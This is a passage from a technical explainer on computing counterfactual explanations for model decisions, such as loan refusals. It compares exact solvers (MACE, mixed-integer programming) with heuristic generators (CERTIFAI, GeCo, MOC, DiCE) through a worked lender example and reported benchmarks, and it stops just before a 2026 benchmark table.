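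Under Manhattan distance, the problem is NP-complete even when k is 1 and the classifier stores one approved case and one refused case. Barceló and colleagues prove this by building the two cases so that moving a feature helps only over the short stretch from the refused case's value to the approved case's value. Each feature is therefore like an item with a weight and a value, and choosing which ones to move is the knapsack problem of packing enough total value without exceeding a weight limit.

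| Model | Distance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of numerical features | Manhattan | Easy |
| Single decision tree | Any sum of separate feature changes | Easy |
| Tree ensemble | Any | NP-hard |
| ReLU network, yes-or-no features | Any | NP-hard |
| ReLU network, numerical features | Largest single change | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, k fixed | Euclidean | Polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, k part of the problem | Euclidean | NP-complete |
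| Nearest neighbours, k fixed | Manhattan | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | Number of changed features | NP-complete |

These results describe how computing time grows in the worst case, so they are a poor guide to any one lender's model. Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for classifiers with k = 1, hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases in under two minutes, including for problems they had proved NP-hard. In one example, the closest counterfactual to an image of a handwritten 4 differs in 13 of 784 pixels, and the classifier labels it a 9. A polynomial-time method, on the other hand, can be impractical. With 1,000 stored cases and k = 5, their bound on the number of flat-sided pieces is 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰.

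Artelt and colleagues prove that for several kinds of model, including ReLU networks, it is hard even to guarantee a nearly closest counterfactual, such as one whose distance is at most 1.5 times the smallest. A method with that guarantee could return "income 38, debt 7" to the refused applicant, because its distance of 1.55 is about 1.41 times the smallest distance, 1.1. A fast heuristic may still find a nearly closest counterfactual most of the time, but we shouldn't expect a general guarantee that it will.

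### MACE: halving the interval

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, introduced an exact method called MACE. It uses a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a logical formula and returns either values that make it true or a proof that none exist. MACE first translates the model into a formula. For the example lender this takes one line, to which MACE adds a second line for the distance:

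income − 2 × debt + 2 × years ≥ 25, and

|income − 30|/10 + |debt − 10|/4 + |years − 2|/2 ≤ δ.

Further lines can fix a person's age or keep incomes within a realistic range. The solver then checks whether all the lines can be true at once. If they can, a valid counterfactual exists within δ, and MACE lowers the upper end of its interval to δ. Otherwise, MACE raises the lower end to δ. Either way, the interval halves. For the refused applicant, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 2 and proceeds as follows.

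| δ | Best score within δ | A possible solver result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | None exists | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 29 | Income 42, debt 9 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 26.5 | Income 42 | 1 to 1.25 |
| 1.125 | 25.25 | Income 41 | 1 to 1.125 |
| 1.0625 | 24.625 | None exists | 1.0625 to 1.125 |

The two rows without a counterfactual distinguish MACE from a heuristic generator, which can also find income 41 but cannot prove that no counterfactual lies within a distance of 1.0625. If the lender records only whole thousands of pounds and whole years, every possible distance is a multiple of 0.05. The only such multiple left in the interval is 1.1, so five queries prove that income 41 is closest. With finer data, the search continues until the interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the number of queries only from 11 to 18.

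Solving each query takes most of the time. The formula contains two cases for every ReLU neuron. Either the weighted sum is at least zero and the neuron outputs it, or the sum is negative and the neuron outputs zero. The solver may have to try both cases for every neuron, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional neuron.

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on Adult (US census records), Credit (credit-card customers) and COMPAS (criminal defendants), with 500 people who had received an unfavourable decision from each model. MACE found a counterfactual for all of them. These are the average times per person under a Manhattan distance, at a tolerance of 0.001:

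| Model | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.6 seconds | 10.6 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Decision tree | 9.6 seconds | 7.6 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| Random forest | 56 seconds | 41 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Network with two layers of 10 neurons | 9.5 hours | 55 minutes | 3 minutes |

A lender could have used MACE for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a curve, or for a forest. It was impractical for a network of 20 hidden neurons, which took nine hours per applicant. The MACE paper's text gives three hours as the upper limit for the network, but its table of run times contains the longer average.

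### Networks as mixed-integer programs

Mohammadi and colleagues attacked that bottleneck with mixed-integer programming, a technique for minimising a quantity when some variables can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. Their encoding gives each neuron a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Let z be the neuron's weighted sum, ẑ its output, and l and u a lower and an upper bound on z. Four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

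ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ u × a, ẑ ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

With a = 1, they force the output to equal z. With a = 0, they force it to be zero.

Suppose the example lender adds a bonus of 3 points for every £1,000 of income above £38,000. A single neuron with z = income − 38 can compute this, and the lender adds 3ẑ to the old score. Once the switch is fixed on or off, the score is a simple sum again. With the neuron off, income cannot exceed 38, and the best counterfactual is the one found above, at a distance of 1.175. With the neuron on, each £1,000 beyond 38 brings 4 points, so an income of 38.75 is enough. This counterfactual is the closest overall, because its distance is only 0.875.

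Two layers of 10 neurons, each with an on/off switch, have 2²⁰ possible settings, or about a million. To avoid trying them all, the solver temporarily lets switches take fractional values such as 0.4. The resulting problem is easy to solve, and its answer is never more than the true distance to the closest counterfactual. If this lower bound for a group of settings exceeds the distance of a counterfactual already found, the solver discards the group. Otherwise it fixes one more switch and repeats.

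How much the solver can discard depends on l and u. If incomes may range from 20 to 60, z lies between −18 and 22. At the applicant's income of 30, a fractional switch then permits an output of 5.5, although the real output is zero. This adds 16.5 points to the score, more than the 11 the applicant lacks, so the underestimate is zero and the solver can discard nothing. If the search covers only distances up to 1, income stays between 20 and 40, the permitted output falls to 1, and the underestimate rises to about 0.62. For this reason, one version of the method starts with a very small distance, doubles it until it finds a counterfactual, and then halves the interval as MACE does, recalculating the bounds each time. Another version minimises the distance directly in one program.

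Mohammadi and colleagues used the same three datasets, again with 500 people from each, and a network of the same size. Their programs found a counterfactual for everyone, matching MACE's distances in far less time than MACE took. At this scale they were even faster than DiCE, a widely used heuristic generator.

Larger networks caused rounding errors inside the solver. On COMPAS, with networks of increasing depth and 50 people per network, the direct version returned a counterfactual for 99.1% of people on average and the doubling version for 93.7%. The errors also sometimes increased the returned distance. A method that is exact in theory can therefore miss the closest counterfactual because of rounding errors.

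### What solvers can handle now

Progress has been greatest for tree ensembles. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) reported mixed-integer programs that found closest counterfactuals within seconds, using orders of magnitude less computation than earlier exact methods. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of solver, including MACE, on ten datasets with 5 to 57 features.

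Their own method relies on trees comparing features only with fixed thresholds. If the thresholds for income anywhere in the ensemble are 35 and 40, then incomes of 36 and 39 take the same path through every tree. The solver can ignore exact incomes and choose among three intervals, measuring distance to the near edge of the chosen one. It must also pick exactly one leaf in each tree, consistent with the chosen intervals, so that the total score favours approval. The search is now finite but still enormous, because 14 features with 50 thresholds each produce about 8 × 10²³ combinations of intervals. Constraint programming, which repeatedly deletes options that conflict with choices already made, removes most of these combinations without examining each one.

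Khouna and colleagues found this approach the fastest overall, but not in every case. A solver based on satisfiability did particularly well on forests in which each tree casts a single vote. Mixed-integer programming remained competitive when trees contribute graded scores and features have a moderate number of thresholds, especially if a lender builds the program once and reuses it for many applicants.

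Neural networks remain harder. The network on which MACE took hours has about 640 adjustable parameters when trained on Adult. *DASH* (2026), which presents a fast heuristic for networks, reports that earlier scalability tests by Mohammadi and colleagues went up to roughly 18,000 parameters, while its own largest test network has more than 100,000. On the smaller tabular problems, it compares the heuristic with an exact solver run under a time limit, which proved its result closest in 3,448 cases. The paper also notes that a solver can spend much of its time on the proof after finding a valid counterfactual. Someone who stops the solver early may therefore have the closest counterfactual without knowing it.

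### Listing every closest counterfactual

The methods so far return one closest counterfactual, even when several tie. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* defines an explanation that lists all of them, following Lewis's requirement that a conditional hold in every closest world. It measures distance as the number of features that change.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home, and anyone who has both a permanent job and a guarantor. An applicant has a permanent job but no guarantor or home. Of the three ways to change one of these facts, gaining a guarantor or buying a home would lead to approval, but losing the job would not. The full explanation is "if you had had a guarantor or owned a home, we would have approved you."

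Numerical features make the list much longer, because counting changes ignores how large they are. For the original example lender, incomes of 41, 50 and 400 all tie at one change, as do any debt of 4.5 or less and any job tenure of 7.5 years or more. Intervals can summarise that list, and the thresholds in tree ensembles supply them automatically. In the paper, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested their procedure on boosted trees, a common kind of ensemble, using 3,755 decisions from 21 datasets. It reached the 300-second limit in 428 cases, about 11%. The lists it completed contained between 1 and 17,697 entries, with a median of 19, which is still a lot to put in a refusal letter.

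The paper also describes an explanation that takes less computation because it doesn't look for the closest change. The software finds a set of features that can be changed to reverse the decision, where changing only some of them could not, whatever their new values. It then works out which other facts must stay the same for the new decision to be certain. For the applicant above, one result is "get a guarantor and keep the permanent job, and we will approve you whether or not you own a home." The method finished for all 3,755 decisions, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for small neural networks.

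### The price of exactness

All these exact methods need the model's internals, meaning its weights, thresholds or stored cases. The title of Karimi and colleagues' paper calls MACE "model-agnostic" because it accepts many kinds of model, but it still needs access to their internals. A refused applicant with black-box access can confirm that an income of 41 would have succeeded, but cannot prove that nothing nearer would have. If the model's form is unknown, then even after a thousand refused queries, the model might still approve a point between them. The lender, or an auditor with white-box access, can prove that a counterfactual is the closest.

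The guarantee also holds only for the distance function and restrictions chosen beforehand. Karimi and colleagues computed closest counterfactuals for the same 500 people under three distances, using a random forest trained on the Adult dataset. Age changed in 13.2% of the counterfactuals when distance was the number of changed features, 20.4% when it was the sum of the changes, and 84.4% when it was the largest single change. Under the sum, forbidding changes of age roughly doubled the distance, on average, for the people affected. Each counterfactual was the closest to within a tiny tolerance, but whether it changed age depended heavily on the distance function, which the person had no part in choosing.

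## How do evolutionary and other heuristic generators work?

A heuristic generator makes changed versions of a person's data, runs the model on each one, and uses the outputs to choose what to try next. Most need only black-box access, so they work on models too large for an exact solver. Some search for the closest counterfactual but may not find it, while others are designed for goals that conflict with closeness.

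### Removing words from a document

In *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, a forerunner of these methods, Martens and Provost (2011) asked why software had put a text in a particular category. The journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, concerns software that keeps advertisements off web pages with adult content. It explains a blocked page with an irreducible set of words whose removal would unblock the page. One such set has six words, including "welcome" and "enter", which look innocent but fit the entrance page that adult sites often have.

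Trying every combination takes too long, since a page with 100 different words has about 75 million sets of five. Martens and Provost use a best-first search instead. Suppose a page contains the words "adult", "enter", "welcome" and "news", with weights of 5, 3, 2 and −1, and the software blocks any page that scores 3 or more. This page scores 9. The search first removes each word alone, which gives scores of 4, 6, 7 and 10, so the page stays blocked. Removing "adult" lowered the score most, so the search next tries removing "adult" with each of the other words. Removing "adult" and "enter" gives 1, and removing "adult" and "welcome" gives 2. Both scores are below 3, so both pairs are explanations, and the search skips any larger set that contains either pair.

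Martens and Provost prove that for models that add up word weights, the first explanation found has as few words as possible. This is because the search takes the heaviest words first, so no other set of the same size can lower the score more.

The proof fails for other models. In the model from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, with the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ and a threshold of 1, removing A₃ lowers the score from 22 to 2, while removing either of the others lowers it only to 11, so the search removes A₃ first. It then has to remove both A₁ and A₂ to change the decision, so the first explanation it finds contains all three features, although removing A₁ and A₂ would have been enough. Martens and Provost add a final step that restores any removed word if the new classification still holds with it back in, which would correct this case. They never needed this step in their experiments.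 They also tried replacing several words in an explanation with fewer others, which shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations and took up to two hours for each.

A loan applicant's income can take hundreds of values, whereas a word can only be present or absent, so a generator for loan data has to choose new values as well as the features to change.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary method that starts with a population of candidates and gives each one a fitness, a number that measures how good it is. Selection keeps the fitter candidates. Crossover makes new candidates by swapping feature values between existing ones, and mutation changes some values at random. This produces the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule is met.

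Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, applied this to counterfactuals. Their stated goal is the closest one:

minimise d(x, c) over c, subject to f(c) ≠ f(x),

where x is the person's data, c a candidate, d the distance and f the model's decision. The fitness of a candidate is 1/d(x, c), so nearer candidates are fitter. The initial population consists of random points that already have the other decision. Its size is the square of the number of features, up to 30,000, which makes nine candidates for the example lender. Four are enough to follow one generation for the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job.

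| Candidate | Origin | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 52, debt 6, years 3 | Random start | 46 | 3.7 |
| Income 45, debt 9 | Random start | 31 | 1.75 |
| Income 38, debt 4 | Random start | 34 | 2.3 |
| Income 33, debt 2, years 8 | Random start | 45 | 5.3 |
| Income 42, debt 9 | Mutation of income 45 | 28 | 1.45 |
| Income 38, debt 7 | Mutation of debt 4 | 28 | 1.55 |
| Income 42, debt 7 | Crossover | 32 | 1.95 |
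| Income 38, debt 9 | Crossover | 24 | 1.05 |

Selection keeps the two nearest starting candidates, at distances of 1.75 and 2.3. Mutation randomly lowers one candidate's income to 42 and raises the other's debt to 7. Crossover then swaps their debts. (CERTIFAI mutates candidates with a probability of 0.2 and crosses them with a probability of 0.5, so a real generation would change fewer of them.) CERTIFAI discards the last candidate because it scores only 24, which the lender would refuse.

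If the search stopped here, the applicant would receive "income 42, debt 9", in which the debt change is unnecessary. Further generations can improve on this, but mutation picks new values at random. If debts range from 0 to 40 in whole thousands, a random new debt will be exactly 10 about one time in 41. The search also discarded the refused candidate, which was close to a better answer. Raising its income by £1,000 gives income 39 and debt 9, which the lender approves at a distance of 1.15, nearer than any valid candidate in the table.

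CERTIFAI stops after a preset number of generations, which Sharma and colleagues chose by trying several values. Unlike MACE, it never proves that there is no valid counterfactual within a given distance, so it cannot guarantee that the one it returns is the closest. For images of handwritten digits, the search used 30,000 candidates per generation for 1,000 generations, which is at most 30 million images. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images.

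### GeCo: few changes first

Schleich, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *GeCo* that CERTIFAI's result depends heavily on its initial population, and that it is unclear how to obtain a good one. Their genetic algorithm starts from the refused applicant alone. It first changes one feature at a time, trying 20 values for each, and adds further changes in later generations. They reason that a person has little use for advice to change many things at once.

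GeCo keeps the 100 best candidates of each generation, including refused ones. A candidate's score, where lower is better, is its distance from the applicant if the model approves it. Otherwise, the score is

(distance + 1) + (1 − M),

where M is the model's output between 0 and 1, with approval above 0.5. Distances in GeCo never exceed 1, so every approved candidate ranks ahead of every refused one, and refused candidates rank higher the nearer they come to approval. Income 38 with debt 9 could therefore survive and improve.

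Crossover in GeCo is also less random than in CERTIFAI. For example, GeCo combines the best candidate that changes only income with the best that changes only debt. It stops when the five best candidates are all valid and none of them is new in the latest generation. On two common datasets with a random forest, the search took between four and five generations and about 15,000 to 18,000 candidates.

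The person who sets up GeCo can write rules about which changes are allowed. For example, a rule can allow age only to rise, or require a higher degree to come with an increase in age of at least four years. The person can also group features, such as education and income, so that GeCo uses only combinations of their values that occur in real records. Such rules can partly correct Wachter and colleagues' treatment of features as independent. If a rule resets the years in the job to 0 whenever income rises by more than £5,000, raising income to 41 no longer changes the decision, and the closest counterfactual becomes income 35 with debt 7, at a distance of 1.25.

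GeCo can miss the closest counterfactual because it samples. If the lender's records contain 400 equally common incomes, a sample of 20 includes 41 only one time in twenty. The standard mutation step changes only features that a candidate has not changed yet, so GeCo never draws a second sample for candidates that change income alone. Later generations can therefore introduce a better income only alongside another change. Suppose the best income in the first sample is 44, at a distance of 1.4. A later generation may add an income of 41 to a candidate with a debt of 9. GeCo then prefers this candidate because its distance is 1.35, even though the debt change is unnecessary.

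Something like this seems to have happened when Schleich, Zhang and colleagues tested GeCo on artificial models whose best answer they knew. When changing one feature was enough, GeCo changed 1.7 on average. The extra changes disappeared when the distance included a penalty for each changed feature. They attribute GeCo's misses to sampling and offer a variant that resamples the features it has already changed, looking for values closer to the original.

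### Four goals at once

CERTIFAI and GeCo both reduce a candidate to one number. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that a good counterfactual has several qualities and that nobody knows in advance how to weigh them against each other. Their method, MOC, minimises four quantities without adding them up:

o₁ = 0 if f(x′) is in Y′, otherwise the smallest |f(x′) − y′| for any y′ in Y′

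o₂ = (1/p) × sum over features j of δ(x′ⱼ, xⱼ)

o₃ = number of features j for which x′ⱼ differs from xⱼ

o₄ = (1/p) × sum over features j of δ(x′ⱼ, rⱼ)

Here x is the person's data, x′ the candidate, f(x′) the model's output, Y′ the range of acceptable outputs, p the number of features and r the real record nearest to the candidate. The four quantities measure how far the output is from the acceptable range, how far the candidate is from the person's data, how many features change, and how far the candidate is from real data. In general, o₄ is a weighted average over several nearest records, but Dandl and colleagues use only one. *counterfactuals* (2023), a guide to a software package that includes MOC, calls the four goals validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility.

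For a numeric feature, δ is the size of the change divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, δ is 1 if the value changed and 0 otherwise. This is the Gower distance, which avoids the division by zero that can occur when changes in yes-or-no features are divided by the median absolute deviation.

Suppose the ranges in the example lender's records are 100 for income, 40 for debt and 20 for years in the job. The Gower distance is then one thirtieth of the distance used so far, so we can keep using the old units. Suppose also that two records resemble the applicant's. One is for an approved borrower with an income of 40, a debt of 6 and 3 years in the job, and the other is for a refused applicant with an income of 29, a debt of 11 and 2 years.

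| Candidate | Points short (o₁) | Distance from applicant (o₂) | Changes (o₃) | Distance from nearest record (o₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Income 38 | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Income 41 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Income 42, debt 9 | 0 | 1.45 | 2 | 1.45 |
| Income 38, debt 7 | 0 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Income 40, debt 6, years 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four goals and better on at least one. The candidate with income 41 dominates the one with income 42 and debt 9 because it is closer to the applicant, changes fewer features, and is equally good on the other two goals. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Here it contains the other five rows.

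"Income 38, debt 7" is on the front even though it is not the closest candidate. It is 0.45 farther from the applicant than income 41 is, but 0.5 nearer to a real person. In the lender's records, people with an income of about 40 owe about 6, so someone with an income of 41 who owes 10 would be unusual. A generator that minimises only distance would drop "income 38, debt 7" as soon as it found income 41, whereas MOC is meant to keep both. The last row is the extreme case of this trade-off because it copies the approved borrower.

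The front also includes points that still lead to a refusal. Changing nothing gives the smallest possible distance, and income 38 comes closer to the target than any other change of that size. A method that treats all four goals as equal will therefore return points that aren't valid counterfactuals.

### How MOC approximates the front

MOC adapts a standard genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which ranks candidates by dominance instead of a single fitness value. The algorithm puts all undominated candidates in a first group, then those undominated among the rest in a second, and so on. It fills the next generation from these groups in order. If only part of a group fits, it prefers candidates with few others nearby, which spreads the population along the front.

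Dandl and colleagues made several changes to suit counterfactuals:

- They measure crowding by feature values as well as by the four goals. Two candidates with similar results can both survive if one changes income and the other changes debt, because the user may be able to do only one of these.
- After crossover and mutation, MOC occasionally resets a feature to the person's own value. Without this, all the features would tend to drift away from it.
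- Features that affect the prediction more are likelier to start out changed. MOC varies each feature alone and measures how much the output moves. For the example lender, if each feature varies evenly over its range, the chance of starting out changed is 99% for income, 66% for debt and 1% for years.
- An optional form of mutation draws new values that are plausible given the candidate's other features.
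- Users can fix features or limit their ranges, and can have MOC push candidates that miss the target too widely into the last groups.

MOC stops after a set number of generations or when its results stop improving. In the main benchmark it ran 20 candidates for 175 generations, so it tested about 3,500 points per person. The result approximates the front, so it may not include the true closest counterfactual.

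Dandl and colleagues tried MOC on a 22-year-old woman in a German credit dataset who wanted a loan over 48 months. The model gave her a 0.41 probability of being a good risk, and the target was at least 0.5. MOC returned 136 points, but only 82 reached the target, even though the search penalised those that fell short. All 82 shortened the loan, and most also reduced the amount. Some were far from her own data but close to real customers.

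A patient in a diabetes dataset shows both the value and the limits of the fourth goal. The model put the patient's risk at 0.89, and the target was below 0.5. One counterfactual changed only the plasma glucose level, from 120 to about 28, at a Gower distance of 0.06 from the patient. A second changed five features and was farther from the patient, at 0.10, but it was much closer to a real record (0.03, compared with 0.10 for the first). A glucose level of 28 would be a medical emergency, so the first counterfactual is a poor alternative even though it is the smaller change. The second, however, lowers the patient's age from 48 to 44, which MOC permits unless someone fixes age in advance. Two others on the list lower glucose to about 3, so the search can keep an absurd point if it does well enough on the other goals.

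In a benchmark on ten datasets, MOC's counterfactuals dominated every valid one from DiCE. They also dominated between 31% and 100% of those from Recourse, a method for linear models, depending on the dataset. Recourse's counterfactuals were often closer to the person but did worse on other goals. The comparison favours MOC because Dandl and colleagues judged all the methods by the four quantities MOC was designed to minimise.

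### Ranking the goals

Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, accept the four goals but not that they are equally important. A plausible, nearby change doesn't help an applicant if it still leads to a refusal. A large front also leaves the applicant to choose among dozens of options. Their method is lexicographic, meaning it compares candidates on the most important goal first and moves to the next only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second.

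A variant of MOC replaces its selection step with a tournament and keeps nearly everything else. The algorithm draws two candidates at random. If their validity scores differ by more than 0.01, the one with the better score wins. Otherwise it compares them on the second goal, then the third and fourth. If they tie on all four, it repeats the comparison without the tolerance. After the last generation, a tournament among all the remaining candidates selects the one the person receives.

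Validity always comes first and plausibility last. Doyle-Finch and Freitas saw no natural order for the number of changes and distance, so they tested both orders. If the number of changes comes before distance, any valid single change beats every valid pair, however large the single change is. If distance comes first, the closest counterfactual usually wins, but the tolerance can still eliminate it. A Gower difference of 0.01 equals 0.3 in the loan example's units, so a single change at 1.35 would tie with income 41 at 1.1, and would win if it were clearly nearer to a real record.

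Their experiments combined five datasets with three kinds of model, with at least 50 people in each of the 15 settings. These are the averages without the extension described below:

| | MOC | Distance before number of changes | Number of changes before distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned points that were valid | 44.7% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Gower distance from the person | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
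| Features changed | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Gower distance from real data | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.070 |

The first row overstates the advantage of ranking. MOC returned a front of about 64 points per person on average, and a front by design includes points that would still be refused. A user can filter these out by checking each point against the model. The lexicographic method returned only one point per person, so if that point was invalid, the person had no valid counterfactual. With a support vector machine on the FICO credit data, this happened to more than half of the people.

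The average in the second row includes the invalid points, many of which are near the person because they do not reach the decision boundary. The row therefore does not show that MOC finds nearer counterfactuals either.

Doyle-Finch and Freitas also compared the returned points pair by pair. By the standard of dominance, about 90% of pairs tied, and MOC won most of the rest. By the lexicographic standard, their own method won 82% or 88% of the time, depending on the order of the goals. Each method did better by the standard built into it, so the comparison can't show which standard is right.

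An applicant told to earn £50,000 may find a job at £55,000, and some models would refuse them at that higher salary. To guard against this, the extended method raises each increased feature in steps towards the highest value in the data, lowers each decreased one towards the lowest, and favours counterfactuals for which the approval holds throughout. With this test included, about 98% of the results were valid. The method can favour a more distant counterfactual over the closest one if the closest is near a region where the model refuses applicants.

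### Searches without evolution

DiCE follows slopes, as Wachter and colleagues' method does, but it searches for several counterfactuals together. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, wanted to give people a choice of feasible actions. As *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out the formula, DiCE minimises

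average loss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

over a set of k candidates. The loss penalises candidates that fail to get the other decision. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) describes it as a hinge-style loss, which falls to zero once a candidate clears the boundary by a margin. The two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, set how much distance and diversity count, and by default they are 0.5 and 1, according to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020).

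Diversity is the determinant of a table of similarities between the candidates. For two candidates at a distance D from each other, the similarity is 1/(1 + D) and the determinant is 1 minus the square of that similarity. Incomes of 41 and 42 are 0.1 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.17. Income 41 and debt 4.5 are 2.475 apart, which gives 0.92. With the default weights and no loss, the formula gives 0.40 for the first pair and −0.30 for the second, and DiCE selects the pair with the lower score. Debt 4.5 is farther from the applicant than income 42 (1.375 against 1.2), but a second income target would add little to the applicant's options.

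Random search is simpler. Schleich, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method for fooling image classifiers. It picks a feature at random, tries five values for it, keeps the best and repeats until the decision changes to an approval. The method changed about three features on average, and different runs can give different explanations for the same person. CFNOW, a tool covered in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), adds a second stage that refines whatever valid counterfactual the first stage finds.

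Another option is to look up the nearest real person the model approves, as Google's What-If Tool does. The search can cover every record, and the result is certain to describe a possible person. For the applicant in the running example, the nearest approved person in the records has income 40, debt 6 and 3 years in the job, at a distance of 2.5. When Schleich, Zhang and colleagues required the real person to satisfy rules such as keeping sex and country of birth unchanged, their version of this method found no suitable person for 2.1% of the people in the Adult dataset.

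Generative models are neural networks that learn from real records to produce new, realistic ones. One kind, the variational autoencoder, can turn a person's data into a counterfactual in a single pass. In a test by Schleich, Zhang and colleagues, such a network was about 15 times faster than GeCo but changed more than five features on average, while GeCo changed fewer than two. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) combines a generative model with an evolutionary search, which returns a front of options that trade plausibility against the size of the change.

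### Missing the closest counterfactual and not seeking it

A generator can fail to return the closest counterfactual because its search missed it or because it optimizes for something else. To tell which, we can ask whether the generator would rank that counterfactual first if it were added to the candidates halfway through the search. CERTIFAI would rank income 41 above every other candidate, and GeCo would do the same under its own distance function. If either returns something else, its search did not find income 41, and more candidates or more generations would make finding it more likely.

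MOC would keep income 41 as one point on its front, alongside "income 38, debt 7". The lexicographic method might return a different single change that is slightly farther away but closer to real data. DiCE might include income 41 in its set, but would select the other members partly for how much they differ from it. A look-up of real cases could return income 41 only if some approved applicant had exactly those features. Running these methods longer would not make them return only the closest counterfactual, because their objectives allow or require other results.

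*Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) requires a counterfactual to make a minimal change, but it also presents DiCE, which accepts larger changes to produce more varied counterfactuals. If a lender's software gives an applicant the answer "income 38, debt 7", the applicant cannot tell whether the search missed "income 41" or found it and ranked it lower because it looks less like a real borrower.

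## How far from the closest are the counterfactuals that heuristics return?

The optimality gap is how much farther away a returned counterfactual is than the closest one. For the refused applicant, "income 38, debt 7" is at a distance of 1.55, and the closest counterfactual, "income 41", is at 1.1. The ratio is about 1.41, so the first is about 41% farther away than the closest. Some papers report the difference instead (0.45), and others report how much an exact method shortens the distance (29% here, because 1.1 is 71% of 1.55). For people near the decision boundary, the ratio can be large even when the difference is small. If an applicant needs £1,000 more income and is told £3,000, the ratio is 3, although the advice is only £2,000 too high.

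Measuring the gap requires knowing the closest distance, which takes an exact method or a check of every possible case. Some exact solvers can bound the gap even if they stop early. Khouna and colleagues note that these solvers track both the best counterfactual so far and a distance within which none exists. After three queries in the MACE search for the example applicant, the best counterfactual was income 42, at a distance of 1.2, and the solver had ruled out everything within 1. Income 42 was therefore at most 20% farther than the closest counterfactual, and the actual figure was 9%.

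### Comparisons from 2020 and 2021

Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with three methods that do not guarantee the closest counterfactual. One looks up the nearest real person with the other decision. Feature Tweaking, which works on forests, takes one tree at a time, changes the person's features so that this tree gives the other decision, and checks whether the whole forest now does too. Actionable Recourse handles linear models. The table shows how much closer MACE's counterfactuals were, on average, under the Manhattan distance and with a tolerance of 0.00001.

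| Model and other method | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, nearest real person | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Random forest, Feature Tweaking | No results | 96% | 28% |
| Logistic regression, Actionable Recourse | 5% | 42% | 10% |
| Small neural network, nearest real person | 93% | 96% | 3% |

A 97% reduction means the other counterfactual was roughly 33 times as far away as the closest one. At the other extreme, the nearest real person in COMPAS was almost as close as the closest counterfactual. COMPAS has few features, so its thousands of records probably include someone similar to almost anybody.

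These averages cover only people for whom both methods found a counterfactual. The original Feature Tweaking never returned one with legitimate feature values, so Karimi and colleagues modified it. The modified version still found none for anyone in Adult. Actionable Recourse found one for 18% of people in Adult. When Karimi and colleagues measured distance by the largest single change, MACE's advantage over Actionable Recourse on Adult rose from 5% to 91%, but the 91% is based on two of 500 people (0.4%).

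MACE's tolerance also affected the distances. With a tolerance of 0.001, its counterfactuals for the Credit forest were on average 39% as far away as the nearest real person, compared with 3% at a tolerance of 0.00001. Many people in Credit must therefore have been so near the boundary that a counterfactual within 0.001 of the closest possible distance was still many times farther away than the closest one.

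Mohammadi and colleagues compared their mixed-integer programs with DiCE on neural networks. They set DiCE's diversity weight to zero so that it looked for a single close counterfactual, which makes the comparison fairer than one with DiCE's default settings. DiCE's counterfactuals were still farther away, and it found none for 2 of the 500 people from the Adult dataset. The difference in distance was larger on bigger networks, although DiCE's running time grew more slowly with network size.

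Feature Tweaking again returned counterfactuals much farther away than the closest ones when Parmentier and Vidal tested it on forests of 100 trees, with 20 cases from each of eight datasets. The total Manhattan distance of its counterfactuals was 1.4 times the total for the closest ones on a dataset of phishing websites, 4.5 times on COMPAS, 4.8 times on a German credit dataset, 10.2 times on Credit, 15.9 times on Adult and 31.7 times on a dataset of online news articles. On the remaining two datasets, which cover spam emails and students' performance, it found no counterfactuals. It was also slower than the exact method on the other six.

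### A benchmark from 2026

In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) compared the counterfactuals from three heuristics with the proven closest ones on five datasets. They used forests of 100 trees, 1,000 cases per forest and five random seeds. Their exact method divides the whole feature space into boxes within which the forest's decision is constant, then finds the nearest box with the other decision. LIRE, one of the heuristics, searches only regions that contain training data. The table gives the average ratio of each method's counterfactual distance to the closest possible distance, followed by the share of cases in which the method found no valid counterfactual.

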